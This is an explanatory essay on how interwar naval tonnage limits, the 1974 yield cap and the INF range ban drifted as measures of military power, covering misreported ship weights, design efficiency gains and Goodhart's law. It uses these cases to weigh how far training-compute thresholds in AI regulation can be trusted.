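# Tonnage, yield and missile range as measures of military power, and what they imply for AI compute thresholds

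## What treaty numbers measure and how they can go wrong

States use arms control agreements to limit the weapons they build, test, keep or sell. Many of these agreements define their limits with a number. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 limited warships by tonnage, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited nuclear tests by explosive yield, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles within a band of ranges. Since 2023, American and European rules on artificial intelligence have similarly used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (usually floating-point operations, or FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model.

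Tonnage, yield and range are proxies for military power. An admiral cares about the weight of an enemy fleet only as a clue to whether it can sink his own. A proxy can become less reliable even when the number itself stays the same. This happened to all three measures, and historians and engineers can trace how, which makes them useful precedents for deciding how far to trust a compute threshold.

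### Why negotiators count things

Fighting power is what a force can do to an opponent in war, as distinct from its size or cost. It depends on design, training, bases and doctrine. Rivals cannot inspect most of these, and even if they could, they would not agree on how much they matter.

The United States Navy faced this problem in 1921, when Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes asked its General Board, a panel of senior officers, for a "yardstick" to govern naval limitation. According to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (Braisted, 1991), the Board took capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) as the ultimate measure of naval power. But it also insisted that a fleet equal to Britain's would not make the United States Britain's equal at sea, because Britain had a worldwide system of bases and a five-to-one lead in large merchant ships fit for conversion to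 cruisers. Because bases have no tonnage, the Washington treaty dealt with them in a separate article, which froze fortifications on listed Pacific islands (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922).

Combining more of these factors into one figure only shifted the disagreement to how each should be weighted. In 1929 American and British officials tried to value cruisers with a formula based on tonnage, age and guns. Even within the US Navy, people preparing for the same negotiation disagreed about the effect of age. Admiral Jones, the Navy's authority on arms limitation, estimated that a cruiser at the end of its twenty-year life kept sixty percent of its original value, while the General Board estimated fifty. The Board decided that the age and gun factors were subjective and that tonnage alone, category by category, was still the most dependable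 measure.

### Proxies, caps and triggers

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. Tonnage was a proxy for a fleet's fighting power, and training compute is a proxy for what an AI model can do.

Laws and treaties attach two kinds of number to a proxy. A cap is a number that nobody may exceed. The 1974 *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (Federation of American Scientists copy) set one by barring both superpowers from underground tests of weapons with a yield above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. A trigger is a number that anyone may exceed, but above which duties or closer scrutiny apply. The EU's AI Act sets one by presuming that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). The developer may still release the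 model, but must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, and report serious incidents. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend using compute this way, as an "initial filter" to help regulators decide where to look, and argue that compute alone should generally not determine which safeguards a model needs.

When a proxy weakens, a cap lets a party gain power that the treaty was meant to deny it, and a trigger lets a dangerous system go unexamined because it falls below the threshold.

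A usable treaty number has to meet four conditions. First, the parties must be able to define it precisely enough that they all assign the same figure to the same object. The 1922 Washington treaty has a paragraph defining a warship's "standard displacement" (its weight when ready for sea but without fuel or reserve feed water) and another sentence setting the ton at 2,240 pounds. Second, the parties must be able to check the number. The Washington powers declared the displacement and dimensions of new ships to one another. The 1987 INF Treaty provided for on-site inspections and continuous monitoring at the gates of former missile factories, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *INF Treaty*.

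The number a treaty limits should be hard to fake, and the best protection is a proxy that cheaters can lower only by giving up capability. Heim and Koessler claim that compute has this advantage because, with a given architecture and training algorithm, a developer who uses less compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a less capable model.

Finally, the number has to rise and fall with what people fear. The case for the yield limit depended on such a link. FAS's account of the agreement's origins, *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, explains that the limit ruled out testing weapons beyond the fractional-megaton range, and that the explosive power of tested warheads mattered for the ability to strike first.

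These conditions conflict. Heim and Koessler concede that risk estimates, tests of a model's capabilities and "effective compute" (compute adjusted for better algorithms) would all track risk more closely than raw compute. They prefer raw compute because regulators can measure it easily and early, before training begins. The General Board made much the same choice in 1929 when it chose tonnage over the formula. Both were careful choices to accept a cruder proxy in exchange for one that people could agree on.

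### The agreements

The tonnage figures for 1930 come from NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, a transcription of the London naval treaty. Unlike the treaties, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an arrangement among exporting countries. Its website describes it as an informal political understanding that places no legally binding obligations on its members, and the Arms Control Association's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* adds that it has no formal mechanism to ensure compliance.

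| Instrument | Dates | Quantity | Number | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington naval treaty | Signed 6 February 1922 | Standard displacement | Capital ships: 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, 175,000 each for France and Italy; 35,000 per ship | Cap | Foreign Relations of the United States |
| London naval treaty | Signed 22 April 1930 | Standard displacement, now also for cruisers, destroyers and submarines | Submarines, for example: 52,700 tons each for the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan | Cap | NavWeaps |
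| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Signed 3 July 1974; in force 11 December 1990 | Yield of underground weapon tests | 150 kilotons, from 31 March 1976 | Cap | FAS |
| MTCR | 16 April 1987 | Range and payload (the weight a missile carries to its target) | 300 km with 500 kg | Trigger for export controls | MTCR; Arms Control Association |
| INF Treaty | Signed 8 December 1987; in force 1 June 1988; United States withdrew 2 August 2019 | Range of ground-launched missiles | 500 to 5,500 km | Cap of zero within the band | U.S. Department of Defense |
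| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Training compute | $10^{26}$ operations | Trigger | Heim and Koessler |
| EU AI Act | August 2024 | Training compute | $10^{25}$ FLOP | Trigger | Heim and Koessler; European Commission |

President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025. The European threshold was still $10^{25}$ in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces.

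### Four routes of drift

Drift is the growing gap between a proxy and what the parties chose it to track. It can arise in four ways, all of which occur in ordinary life.

The simplest way a treaty number can go wrong is miscounting, either because a country manipulates the measurement or because the measuring method is inaccurate. The 1922 treaty let finished ships keep the tonnage rating their own navy had given them, so the totals mixed national systems of measurement from the start. With nuclear tests, the difficulty was that nobody could predict the yield exactly, so the two superpowers agreed to overlook one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

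Drift also comes from getting more power out of each counted unit. In the 1920s the American navy wanted to raise the elevation of the heavy guns on some of its capital ships, which would let them fire farther without adding a ship to the fleet, and Britain objected bitterly. AI developers do the equivalent when they use a better training method to reach the same performance with less compute.

Some military power comes from qualities that a treaty doesn't measure. The 1974 treaty capped the yield of tested weapons but not their accuracy, although a more accurate warhead needs less yield to destroy its target. This problem is easy to confuse with that of the stronger coffee, where each counted unit becomes more potent, but the remedies differ. A stricter limit on cups still cuts the caffeine, whereas a lower cap on yield does nothing to limit accuracy, which needs its own rule.

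The remaining way a cap can fail is migration, in which power moves to a class that the cap does not cover. The INF ban on land-based missiles did not extend to sea-based or air-delivered ones, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* notes. The Washington treaty set total tonnages only for capital ships and aircraft carriers, so a navy could build as many cruisers as it could afford, provided that each stayed within 10,000 tons and carried guns of no more than 8 inches. The London treaty set totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the three largest navies, but it exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less.

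### Goodhart's law and the question of intent

Economists and computer scientists know the general problem as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary economics in 1975, he said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The best-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this wording and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with making it popular.

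David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant split Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* describes. In the regressional kind, the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, so a coach who drafts basketball players by height alone gets tall players who are not the best ones. In the extremal kind, optimization pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. In the causal kind, the proxy and the goal move together, but the proxy does not cause the goal, so changing the proxy leaves the goal where it was. Only the adversarial kind requires an opponent, whom *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes as attempting to game the chosen proxy.

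The damage depends on the size of the rare large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows this with a very basic model, $M = G + \xi$, where $M$ is the measure, $G$ the goal and $\xi$ the discrepancy between them. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, which has few extreme values, Goodhart's law is very weak. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's own distribution, huge discrepancies are more common than huge successes, and among the top scores on $M$, a higher score goes with a lower $G$.

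That model describes people who push a measure up, whereas a treaty cap fixes the measure and leaves the parties to pursue the goal itself. Rearranged, the equation reads $G = M - \xi$. With $M$ stuck at the cap, the parties can gain fighting power only by making $\xi$ more negative, which means finding a design that the measure undervalues. Naval architects working under a tonnage ceiling look for such designs. Whether they gain a little or a lot depends on how far the measure can undervalue a ship, which cannot be determined from the treaty text.

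Most of these failures can happen without bad faith. Falsifying a count requires it, but parties also miscount honestly when they mix units or rely on uncertain instruments. More power per unit is mostly the result of ordinary technical progress. Heim and Koessler treat growth in algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, as a gradual advance in technique, distinct from circumvention. Uncounted qualities improve in the same way, since a military wants accurate missiles whether or not a treaty limits their warheads. A cap does strengthen the motive, because a designer who cannot add tons has more reason to save them. Migration is harder to classify. It often begins as a deliberate and lawful choice to build where no limit applies, but a new class of weapon can also overtake the capped one simply because technical advances make it more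 useful.

Inspectors can catch a false count, but when a party has grown stronger while staying within the limit, the only remedy is to change the limit or count something else. Article XXI of the 1922 treaty called for a conference eight years after the treaty came into force to consider changes in view of "possible technical and scientific developments", with amendment by mutual agreement. Under the AI Act, the Commission can amend the compute threshold by delegated act, and the grounds listed in the law include algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since less compute then achieves the same capability, while cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, since ever smaller developers would otherwise fall under rules written for the largest.

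## How warship tonnage was defined, counted and misreported

When Hughes opened the Washington conference in November 1921, he proposed to measure each navy's strength by the total tonnage of its capital ships. Tonnage here meant displacement, the weight of water a floating ship pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship and which naval architects already calculated for every design. Admiral Beatty, the professional head of the Royal Navy, preferred to compare fleets by the number of ships. But then a 20,000-ton battleship such as the American *Delaware* would count the same as the 41,200-ton British *Hood*, and every navy would have a reason to build each ship as large as it could.

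American admirals explained the case for tonnage more fully in 1930, at the Senate hearings on the London treaty (U.S. Senate, *London Naval Treaty of 1930*, 1930). Rear Admiral Chase argued that nobody could compute fighting strength exactly. He thought it was fair to give each nation the same tonnage and let it build the ships it needed, within maximum sizes for ships and guns. Admiral Jones called parity in combatant tonnage the only practical basis for agreement. Yet both men were among the ten officers who held that equal combatant strength was not enough for real parity. They defended tonnage as a fair way to ration shipbuilding, and only loosely as a measure of power.

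### The limits

Hughes first suggested 500,000 tons of capital ships each for Britain and the United States and 300,000 for Japan. No new ship was to exceed 35,000 tons, which, as The Spectator (1921) pointed out, was less than *Hood*'s tonnage. The totals rose because Japan refused to scrap one battleship, *Mutsu*. According to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, *Mutsu* had entered service only weeks before, and schoolchildren's donations had paid for much of it. In return for letting Japan keep the ship, the United States completed two more ships and Britain gained the right to build two new ones.

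The final totals in Foreign Relations of the United States, from 525,000 tons for each of the two largest navies down to 175,000 for France and Italy, are all multiples of the 35,000-ton limit on a single ship. They amount to fifteen battleships of the largest permitted size each for the United States and the British Empire, nine for Japan, and five each for France and Italy. (Braisted's lecture prints 535,000 for the top figure, which is a slip.)

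These totals applied to replacement tonnage, and existing fleets could exceed them. The treaty's list of ships to be kept left Britain with 558,950 tons once its two new battleships were finished, against 525,850 for the United States. Apart from a few listed exceptions, nobody could lay down a replacement until November 1931, so the list was the main limit for the first ten years.

A capital ship could carry guns of up to 16 inches. Naval Gazing traces the cruiser limits, 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, to Britain's *Hawkins* class. The limits on individual ships also applied to warships that a signatory's shipyards built for other countries.

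The treaty also defined a capital ship as any new warship, other than a carrier, that weighed more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun larger than 8 inches. A cruiser that came out a few hundred tons too heavy was therefore legally a capital ship that its owner had no right to build, so the navy had a strong reason to report its weight as 10,000 tons.

### What the treaty weight included

Standard displacement includes the crew, engines, guns, ammunition, provisions, the crew's fresh water, and all the stores "intended to be carried in war". It excludes only fuel and reserve feed water, which is spare fresh water for the boilers, so water already in the boilers counts.

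The obvious alternative was to weigh ships with a fixed fraction of their fuel and stores aboard, perhaps a half or two-thirds. Naval Gazing reports that the American delegates objected because their ships had to cross the Pacific and needed far more fuel than, for example, Italian ships that would fight in the Mediterranean. If fuel counted, an American ship would have to give up guns or armour to carry it, and would be weaker than an Italian ship of the same treaty weight. Naval Gazing cites no document for this, but the account fits the American navy's concerns at the time.

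Excluding fuel from the tonnage count helped the United States most, along with any other navy that planned to fight far from its bases. It helped Italy least. It removed only part of the handicap for long-range ships, because larger fuel tanks need a larger hull, and the hull's weight still counted.

The treaty definition could lower a ship's tonnage substantially. The Naval Historical Center's *U.S. AirPlane Carriers No. 1 & 2* reproduces an American design of April 1922 for turning unfinished battlecruisers into aircraft carriers. Its normal displacement was 38,830 tons. Under the treaty definition, its displacement was 33,000 tons, which was 15 percent less and exactly the limit for such conversions.

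No ship went to sea in the standard condition, since a ship without fuel cannot steam. To check the figure from how deep a ship sat in the water, an observer would also have to know how much fuel and feed water were aboard and subtract their weight.

The words "intended to be carried in war" also made the weight depend partly on what the owner said it intended. In the comments under Naval Gazing's post, one reader recalls that the United States reclassified half the ammunition storage in one class of cruisers as "emergency reserves", so that the shells no longer counted. The blog's author adds that some warships had compartments along the hull to absorb a torpedo's explosion, and that a navy could keep these dry in peacetime and leave the water out of the declared weight. The treaty's definition mentions the crew's water and the boilers' water but not water used as protection. These are enthusiasts'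 recollections, without references, but the treaty's text does contain the gaps they describe.

### Legend tons and the British total

Standard displacement applied only to ships finished after the treaty, and older ships kept their national ratings. The drafters converted metric tons to tons of 2,240 pounds, which reduced France's listed 221,170 metric tons to about 217,700, but they did not correct for differences in what each navy included in the weight.

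Britain rated its ships in "legend" tons. These were ordinary tons, but the figure came from the legend, the summary of weights in a ship's design, and could be well below the weight of the finished ship. At the Geneva naval conference of 1927, the British disclosed that their capital ships came to about 604,000 standard tons. Braisted calls this a "battleship shock" for the Americans, who had aimed at a ratio of 5:5:3 for Britain, the United States and Japan and now found something closer to 6:5:3. With the treaty's figures for the American and Japanese fleets, the ratio is about 5.7:5:2.9.

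The increase in the total is odd because standard displacement excludes fuel. In the House of Commons in March 1929, Sir Cyril Cobb assumed that the new method would considerably reduce the recorded tonnage of every country's pre-war ships. The Admiralty's spokesman did not correct him, and replied only that the Navy List showed standard displacement just for ships completed since the treaty (Hansard, 1929). The most likely explanation is that the legend weights dated from the original designs and the ships had since grown heavier through wartime additions and later refits.

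The Americans also had less reason to be shocked than Braisted's account suggests, because some of their officials evidently knew in 1921 that British figures ran low. *Smaller Navies*, a newspaper report of December 1921, said that Britain's two new battleships could be 35,000 legend tons each, or 37,000 tons by American calculations. The final treaty held both ships to 35,000 standard tons, so somebody had noticed the difference and removed it for new construction. Hughes's opening proposal had put the British fleet at about 600,000 tons, while the treaty lists the fleet's 22 ships at 580,450.

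They may not have minded much, because the negotiators were already adjusting tonnage for quality by rough judgment. *Capital Ships*, a cable from Washington dated 20 December 1921, gave provisional totals of 582,050 tons for Britain and 525,850 for the United States, and explained that the two were regarded as equal in value because the British ships were less modern. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes* for January 1923, a senior American officer outside the negotiations complained that the final totals gave Britain an advantage of practically one capital ship. Whether the final gap of 33,100 tons was fair compensation for older ships or an extra battleship depended on how much a modern design was worth, which the treaty did not quantify.

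### The 3,000-ton allowance

The treaty was meant to stop navies from rebuilding the ships they kept. Navies could not change the side armour, or the number, calibre or general type of mounting of the main guns, although France and Italy had more freedom and Britain could finish work already begun on *Renown*. But they could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to each ship. In practice this meant thicker decks, or bulges along the hull to keep a torpedo's explosion away from the ship's vital parts.

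The allowance came to 54,000 tons for the eighteen American capital ships and 60,000 tons for the twenty British ones. Each total is more than one and a half times the tonnage of the largest battleship permitted. Deck armour added against bombs also helps in a gun duel, because shells fired from long range fall steeply and hit the deck. Naval Gazing notes that the delegates seem not to have realised this.

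Navies also disagreed over whether the words "general type of mounting" barred them from raising the elevation of existing guns. According to Naval Gazing, the Americans at first read the clause as a ban, while the British read it more loosely. That account is hard to reconcile with Braisted, the better authority, who describes British objections.

The United States made the boldest use of the allowance with *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, the two battlecruisers it converted into carriers. The treaty let each signatory convert two capital ships into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. American designers could not make effective carriers at that weight, so the United States claimed that the 3,000 tons allowed for air and submarine protection applied to them as well. For nearly their whole careers the navy listed them at 33,000 tons with a note, although they displaced 36,000. The claim stretched the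 clause, which deals with reconstructing "retained" ships and adding protection to "existing tonnage", because these two were unfinished hulls that became a different kind of ship. But the Americans could point to a sentence in the treaty, and they did not hide the extra weight.

### Declarations and overweight ships

Under the 1922 treaty, each power had to tell the others the standard displacement, waterline length, beam and mean draft (the depth of the hull below the water) of each new capital ship or carrier, both when it laid the ship down and when it completed her. The other powers had no right to board the ship or see the drawings to check these figures. The London treaty of 1930 extended this exchange to cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

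Declaring a ship's weight both at the start and on completion makes it possible, at least in principle, to tell a design error from a deception. Designers estimate the weight years before the ship floats, and ships often come out heavier than planned. An honest navy would then declare a higher figure on completion, and the other navies would know it had broken the limit. A navy that knows the finished weight but repeats the original figure is deceiving them.

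Japan's *Mogami*-class cruisers are the best-known case, and Naval Gazing says they were probably the worst violators of the tonnage limits. The US Division of Naval Intelligence's *Mogami Class* (1942), a recognition sheet, lists them at 8,500 tons "official" and 14,000 tons "estimated", which is 65 percent higher.

The sheet does not give the loading condition for the estimate, and it lists 2,400 tons of fuel oil, which standard displacement would exclude. Subtracting all the oil still leaves about 11,600 tons, more than a third above the official figure. By 1942, 8-inch guns had also replaced the ships' original 6-inch guns, so some of the weight may have been added after Japan left the treaty system. The sheet is good evidence that the official figure was false by 1942, but weaker evidence of how false it was when Japan first declared it.

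The dimensions on the sheet show how such a lie could work. A ship's weight in tons is roughly

$$\Delta = \frac{L \times B \times T \times C_b}{35}$$

where $L$, $B$ and $T$ are the waterline length, beam and draft in feet, 35 cubic feet of seawater weigh one ton, and $C_b$ is the share of the surrounding box that the hull fills. For a cruiser $C_b$ is usually between 0.5 and 0.6. The sheet gives a length of 630 feet, a beam of 59 feet 9 inches and a draft of 14 feet 9 inches. A solid box of that size would displace about 15,900 tons. At 8,500 tons the hull fills 54 percent of the box, which is normal. At 14,000 tons it would have to fill 88 percent, which is the shape of a barge.

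The draft on the sheet fits the official weight but is too shallow for the estimated 14,000 tons. At that weight, a hull of ordinary shape with the same length and beam would sit about nine feet deeper. Rivals could estimate length and beam from photographs, but draft was hard to see and changed with the fuel aboard. A navy could therefore understate both draft and displacement and still produce figures that agreed with one another.

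Naval Gazing guesses that false draft figures could hide an excess of perhaps 30 percent before the cheating became increasingly obvious. That seems about right for *Mogami* once the weight of its oil is subtracted.

The table compares the figures that a navy or treaty used with the higher figures for the same ships.

| Ships | Listed tons | Higher figure | Excess | Reason for the gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
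| British capital ships under the 1922 treaty | 558,950 | About 604,000 | 8% | National ratings, which the treaty permitted for old ships | Foreign Relations of the United States; Braisted |
| *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, each | 33,000 | 36,000 | 9% | Open but doubtful claim to the 3,000-ton allowance | Naval Gazing |
| *Mogami* class, each | 8,500 | 14,000 (American estimate, 1942) | 65% | False declaration, perhaps with later additions | Division of Naval Intelligence |

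Historians usually count other ships as overweight too, including Japan's *Myoko* and *Takao* cruisers, Italy's *Zara* class, and Germany's *Admiral Hipper* and *Bismarck*. Germany never signed the Washington treaty, but accepted tonnage limits in a 1935 naval agreement with Britain. Excess weight alone does not prove deceit in any of these cases, and for some later ships it did not breach any limit. Naval Gazing notes that nearly all the battleships designed under the treaties were overweight, because navies finished them after the limits had lapsed.

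Without inspectors, rivals depended on naval intelligence, which could be badly wrong. Japan left the treaty system in 1936 and no longer had to declare anything. Its diplomats hinted that its next battleships might reach 40,000 tons, and according to the website Navy General Board, the British and Americans believed they would displace at least 43,000. The first of them, *Yamato*, displaced more than 60,000.

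## How designers got more fighting power from each treaty ton

The 1922 treaty limited a cruiser's total weight and gun size, but designers could divide the weight as they liked between hull, engines, armour and weapons. Over the next fifteen years they became much better at getting fighting power from the same tonnage, so a navy could gain on its rivals without misreporting its tonnage.

### How the upper limit became the usual size

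Most cruisers built around the time of the First World War were small. Britain's *Arethusa* of 1914 displaced 3,530 tons, and the American *Omaha* class, with 6-inch guns, about 7,050. Some older armoured cruisers were larger, but the battlecruiser had made them obsolete. The exception among the newer ships was Britain's *Hawkins* class, the model for the Washington limits, at about 9,800 tons with seven 7.5-inch guns.

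After 1922 all five treaty navies built up to those limits. Sims, Bosworth and colleagues (2005) conclude in *Historical Review of Cruiser Characteristics, Roles and Missions*, a study for the US Navy, that the limit unintentionally became a minimum as well as a maximum. In 1922 France ordered cruisers of 7,250 tons with 6.1-inch guns. Its next class, *Duquesne*, had the same arrangement of guns, but with 8-inch guns and a 10,000-ton hull.

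The treaty gave navies little reason to build smaller cruisers. It didn't limit total cruiser tonnage, so a navy that built a 7,000-ton ship saved money but gained no right to an extra one, and its ship might meet a 10,000-ton opponent. Soon after the London conference, an American writing for the U.S. Naval Institute said his navy felt it needed 10,000-ton cruisers because they were the most powerful allowed in their class and because other navies had them.

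The table shows the growth in 8-inch cruisers. The 1927 figures come from Braisted, and most of the 1930 figures come from the First Lord of the Admiralty's answers to Parliament in April and July, both in Hansard (1930).

| Navy | 1927 | 1930 |
|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 13 building | 15, after cancelling three |
| United States | 2 laid down, of 8 that Congress had authorised | 10 built or building, with money for 5 more; the London treaty allowed 18 |
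| Japan | 8 building or projected | 12 |

France and Italy each had a programme of seven ships by the early 1930s. The Americans started late, but after the Geneva conference failed in 1927, they expanded their programme to 23 by February 1929.

Some of these ships would probably have appeared without a treaty. By 1922 the US Navy had spent two years designing 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns and had decided that nothing smaller was worth building for the Pacific. Japan had adopted the 8-inch gun after *Hawkins* visited. The treaty's influence is clearer in Europe, where, as the Naval Institute writer pointed out, the war had given navies no reason to want such a ship.

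The London treaty of 1930 added a limit on total cruiser tonnage, so each large cruiser Britain built now used up tonnage that could have gone to others. Because Britain needed many cruisers to protect its trade, it shrank its light cruisers from about 7,000 tons to 5,250. The American General Board made the opposite choice for the last two ships of its 10,000-ton *Brooklyn* class. It did not know whether any limit on total tonnage would survive after 1936, so it decided that the power of each ship mattered more than the number of ships.

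### The weight budget

For a treaty cruiser, the designer had to satisfy

$$W_{\text{hull}} + W_{\text{machinery}} + W_{\text{armour}} + W_{\text{weapons}} + W_{\text{stores}} \le 10{,}000 \text{ tons}$$

with fuel left out of the sum. A ton saved on one item was available for another.

Designers had to trade armour against speed, because a little more speed took much more engine power. One cruiser of the period needed 61,000 horsepower to make 30 knots and 110,000 to make 32.75, or 80 percent more power for 9 percent more speed. The French *Duquesne* class had engines of 120,000 horsepower and no armour except thin plates around the magazines. In the next class, the designers kept the hull dimensions and gave up some engine power for protection. Britain's chief naval constructor meant to leave side armour off the *Kent* class entirely, while the Admiralty wanted 33 knots. They compromised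 on 31.5 knots and a belt of armour one inch thick.

Designers could avoid some of these trades by making the parts lighter. Builders normally bolted armour onto a finished hull, over a layer of teak, so it added weight but no strength. *Arethusa*'s designers had riveted a belt of tough steel into the hull as part of its structure, and Japanese designers used the same idea in their first 8-inch cruisers. The Americans went from ten guns in four turrets to nine guns in three, which saved the weight of a turret and its armour. For the *Brooklyn* class, they estimated that running the hull's frames lengthwise and using more high-grade steel would free 280 tons for protection.

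Welding saved weight by eliminating rivets and much of the overlapping plate that riveted joints need. Japan's *Mogami* class combined welding with light alloys in the superstructure. Hotter steam at higher pressure allowed smaller boilers, which in the last two *Brooklyns* made room for two separate engine rooms, so a single hit was less likely to stop the ship. According to a newspaper report of the time, *Show New Cruisers Well Protected*, weight savings allowed the later American 8-inch cruisers to carry the strongest deck armour yet.

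Designers also looked for weight that might not count towards standard displacement. American plans balanced the guns with drinking water in the overhanging backs of the turrets, on the wishful theory that the water might be exempt.

The Americans had put little effort into saving weight before 1922. Sims and colleagues credit the treaty with making it a priority in new ship designs. The tonnage cap therefore helped to create the efficiency gains that later made it less effective at limiting fighting power.

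### Two American cruisers compared

*Salt Lake City* and *Wichita* were 8-inch cruisers with almost identical listed displacements. Both figures exceed 10,000 tons because they include fuel.

| | *Salt Lake City* | *Wichita* |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | January 1929 | November 1937 |
| Displacement | 11,568 tons | 11,581 tons |
| 8-inch guns | Ten, in four turrets | Nine, in three turrets |
| Firing | Firing three guns of a turret together could damage the hull | Crew could load and fire each gun separately, for a tighter spread of shells |
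| Protection | Very light | Heavier throughout, with smaller main compartments |
| Behaviour at sea | Low sides and a sharp, deep roll | Higher sides and, on the designers' estimate, better stability |

*Wichita* had fewer guns than the older *Salt Lake City* but was better in almost every other respect. When American designers began improving on *Salt Lake City* in the mid-1920s, they saw no way to protect a 10,000-ton cruiser much better. By the mid-1930s they could give such a ship's guns, engines and magazines adequate armour within the same limit.

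Technology accounts for only part of the improvement. *Salt Lake City* came out 900 tons lighter than planned because her designers had estimated her weight too cautiously. She could have carried another 900 tons of armour. That is more than three times the weight designers later hoped to save through better framing and steel in the *Brooklyns*. Later designers gained fighting power simply by using the whole allowance. Some ships then came out heavier than planned, including *Indianapolis*, which displaced 12,755 tons instead of 11,574. If *Wichita* also came out heavy, some of her advantage came from extra weight.

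Designs did not always improve much from one decade to the next. Britain's *Cornwall*, of the *Kent* class, had eight 8-inch guns and was slightly faster than *Hawkins*, on similar tonnage. A contestant in the U.S. Naval Institute's 1938 essay prize thought the two ships differed little, although *Hawkins* was popular and people called *Cornwall* a "tin-clad".

### The *Deutschland* class

The Treaty of Versailles allowed Germany to replace its old battleships, but only with ships of 10,000 tons or less. The Allies assumed that ships this small would be slow coastal-defence vessels like those of the Scandinavian navies. The treaty did not limit the calibre of the guns, although an Allied commission had the authority to limit it.

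German designers considered a slow, heavily armoured ship with four 15-inch guns and a 32-knot cruiser with 8-inch guns before settling on something in between. *Deutschland* carried six 11-inch guns, had a design speed of 26 knots and could travel 10,000 nautical miles at 20 knots. Treaty cruisers could catch her but had much smaller guns, while most battleships could sink her but were too slow to catch her. Battlecruisers could do both, and the Naval Institute writer counted seven of them in the world.

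The pocket battleship's builders welded more than 90 percent of her hull, which cut its weight by about 15 percent. A magazine article, *Welding of "Pocket" Battleship Saved 500 Tons for Arms*, puts the saving at 500 tons. The two figures are consistent if a riveted hull would have weighed about 3,300 tons, a third of the ship's permitted total. Her diesel engines also saved weight and helped give her a long range.

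But the Germans also exceeded the limit. They declared all three ships of the class at 10,000 tons, when the real standard displacements were 10,600 for *Deutschland*, 11,550 for *Admiral Scheer* and 12,340 for *Admiral Graf Spee*. Even *Deutschland*'s excess was larger than the saving from welding, and *Graf Spee*'s was more than four times that saving. Sims and colleagues note that Germany also used the Washington definition of displacement, which leaves out fuel, to build larger light cruisers than the Versailles treaty had intended. *Deutschland* could carry 2,700 tons of fuel that its standard displacement did not include.

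Germany offered to stop work on the first ship if the other powers admitted it to the Washington treaty with 125,000 tons of capital ships. Britain and the United States favoured concessions, but France refused. France then built the *Dunkerque* class. At 26,500 tons, each ship was about twice the size and cost of a *Deutschland*. Germany built *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* in response, which weighed 31,500 metric tons on delivery.

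The German design proved good but not overwhelming in battle. In December 1939 one heavy and two light British cruisers fought *Graf Spee* to a standstill off the River Plate, and her captain, believing that British reinforcements had arrived, scuttled her. The three cruisers had a combined standard displacement of about 22,500 tons, almost twice hers, but none had a gun larger than 8 inches.

### Distorted ships

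The American naval constructor Van Keuren called the 8-inch cruiser "an artificial type" and said its designers had sacrificed protection. Sir William Berry, a former head of British naval construction, wrote that one well-placed salvo of 8-inch shells would put such a ship out of action. The Naval Institute writer added that the 8-inch cruiser was too slow to catch a 33-knot light cruiser and too weak to survive against a battle line.

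Some faults came from saving weight badly. *Salt Lake City* rolled so violently on a voyage to Guantanamo in 1931 that the topmast carrying her long-range radio aerials broke. In the *Brooklyn* class, designers left out the forward armour belt and accepted higher stresses in the hull. When *Savannah*, a ship of that class, ran over her own anchor chain in a gale, the chain sliced through her bow.

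Japan went furthest in fitting heavy armament to light hulls. In 1934 the torpedo boat *Tomozuru*, small enough not to count toward the London treaty's tonnage totals, capsized in a storm because it carried too many weapons for its hull. The *Mogami* cruisers followed in 1935. Japan had announced that they would carry fifteen 6.1-inch guns and reach 37 knots on 8,500 tons. When the first two ships fired their guns on trials, welded seams opened, and the turrets often jammed because the hull bent. The ships were also dangerously unstable. The navy removed some anti-aircraft guns and later widened the hulls, which raised the standard displacement to 11,200 tons and cut the speed to 35 knots.

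By then the announcement had affected American design. The US Navy had been planning a light cruiser with about twelve guns and more armour. It gave up protection to fit fifteen guns and match *Mogami*, a ship that Japan could not build safely at the declared weight.

Treaty cruisers were still useful. In the American fleet they replaced old battleships in the scouting force, and they were fast enough to escort the new aircraft carriers.

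### Power that weighed almost nothing

Some of the most important improvements hardly affected tonnage. Japan's Type 93 torpedo, which Americans later nicknamed the Long Lance, burned its fuel with oxygen instead of compressed air. It could run about 20 kilometres at nearly 50 knots, several times as far as American destroyer torpedoes at a similar speed. Each torpedo weighed less than three tons, so two dozen took up under 1 percent of a cruiser's treaty weight.

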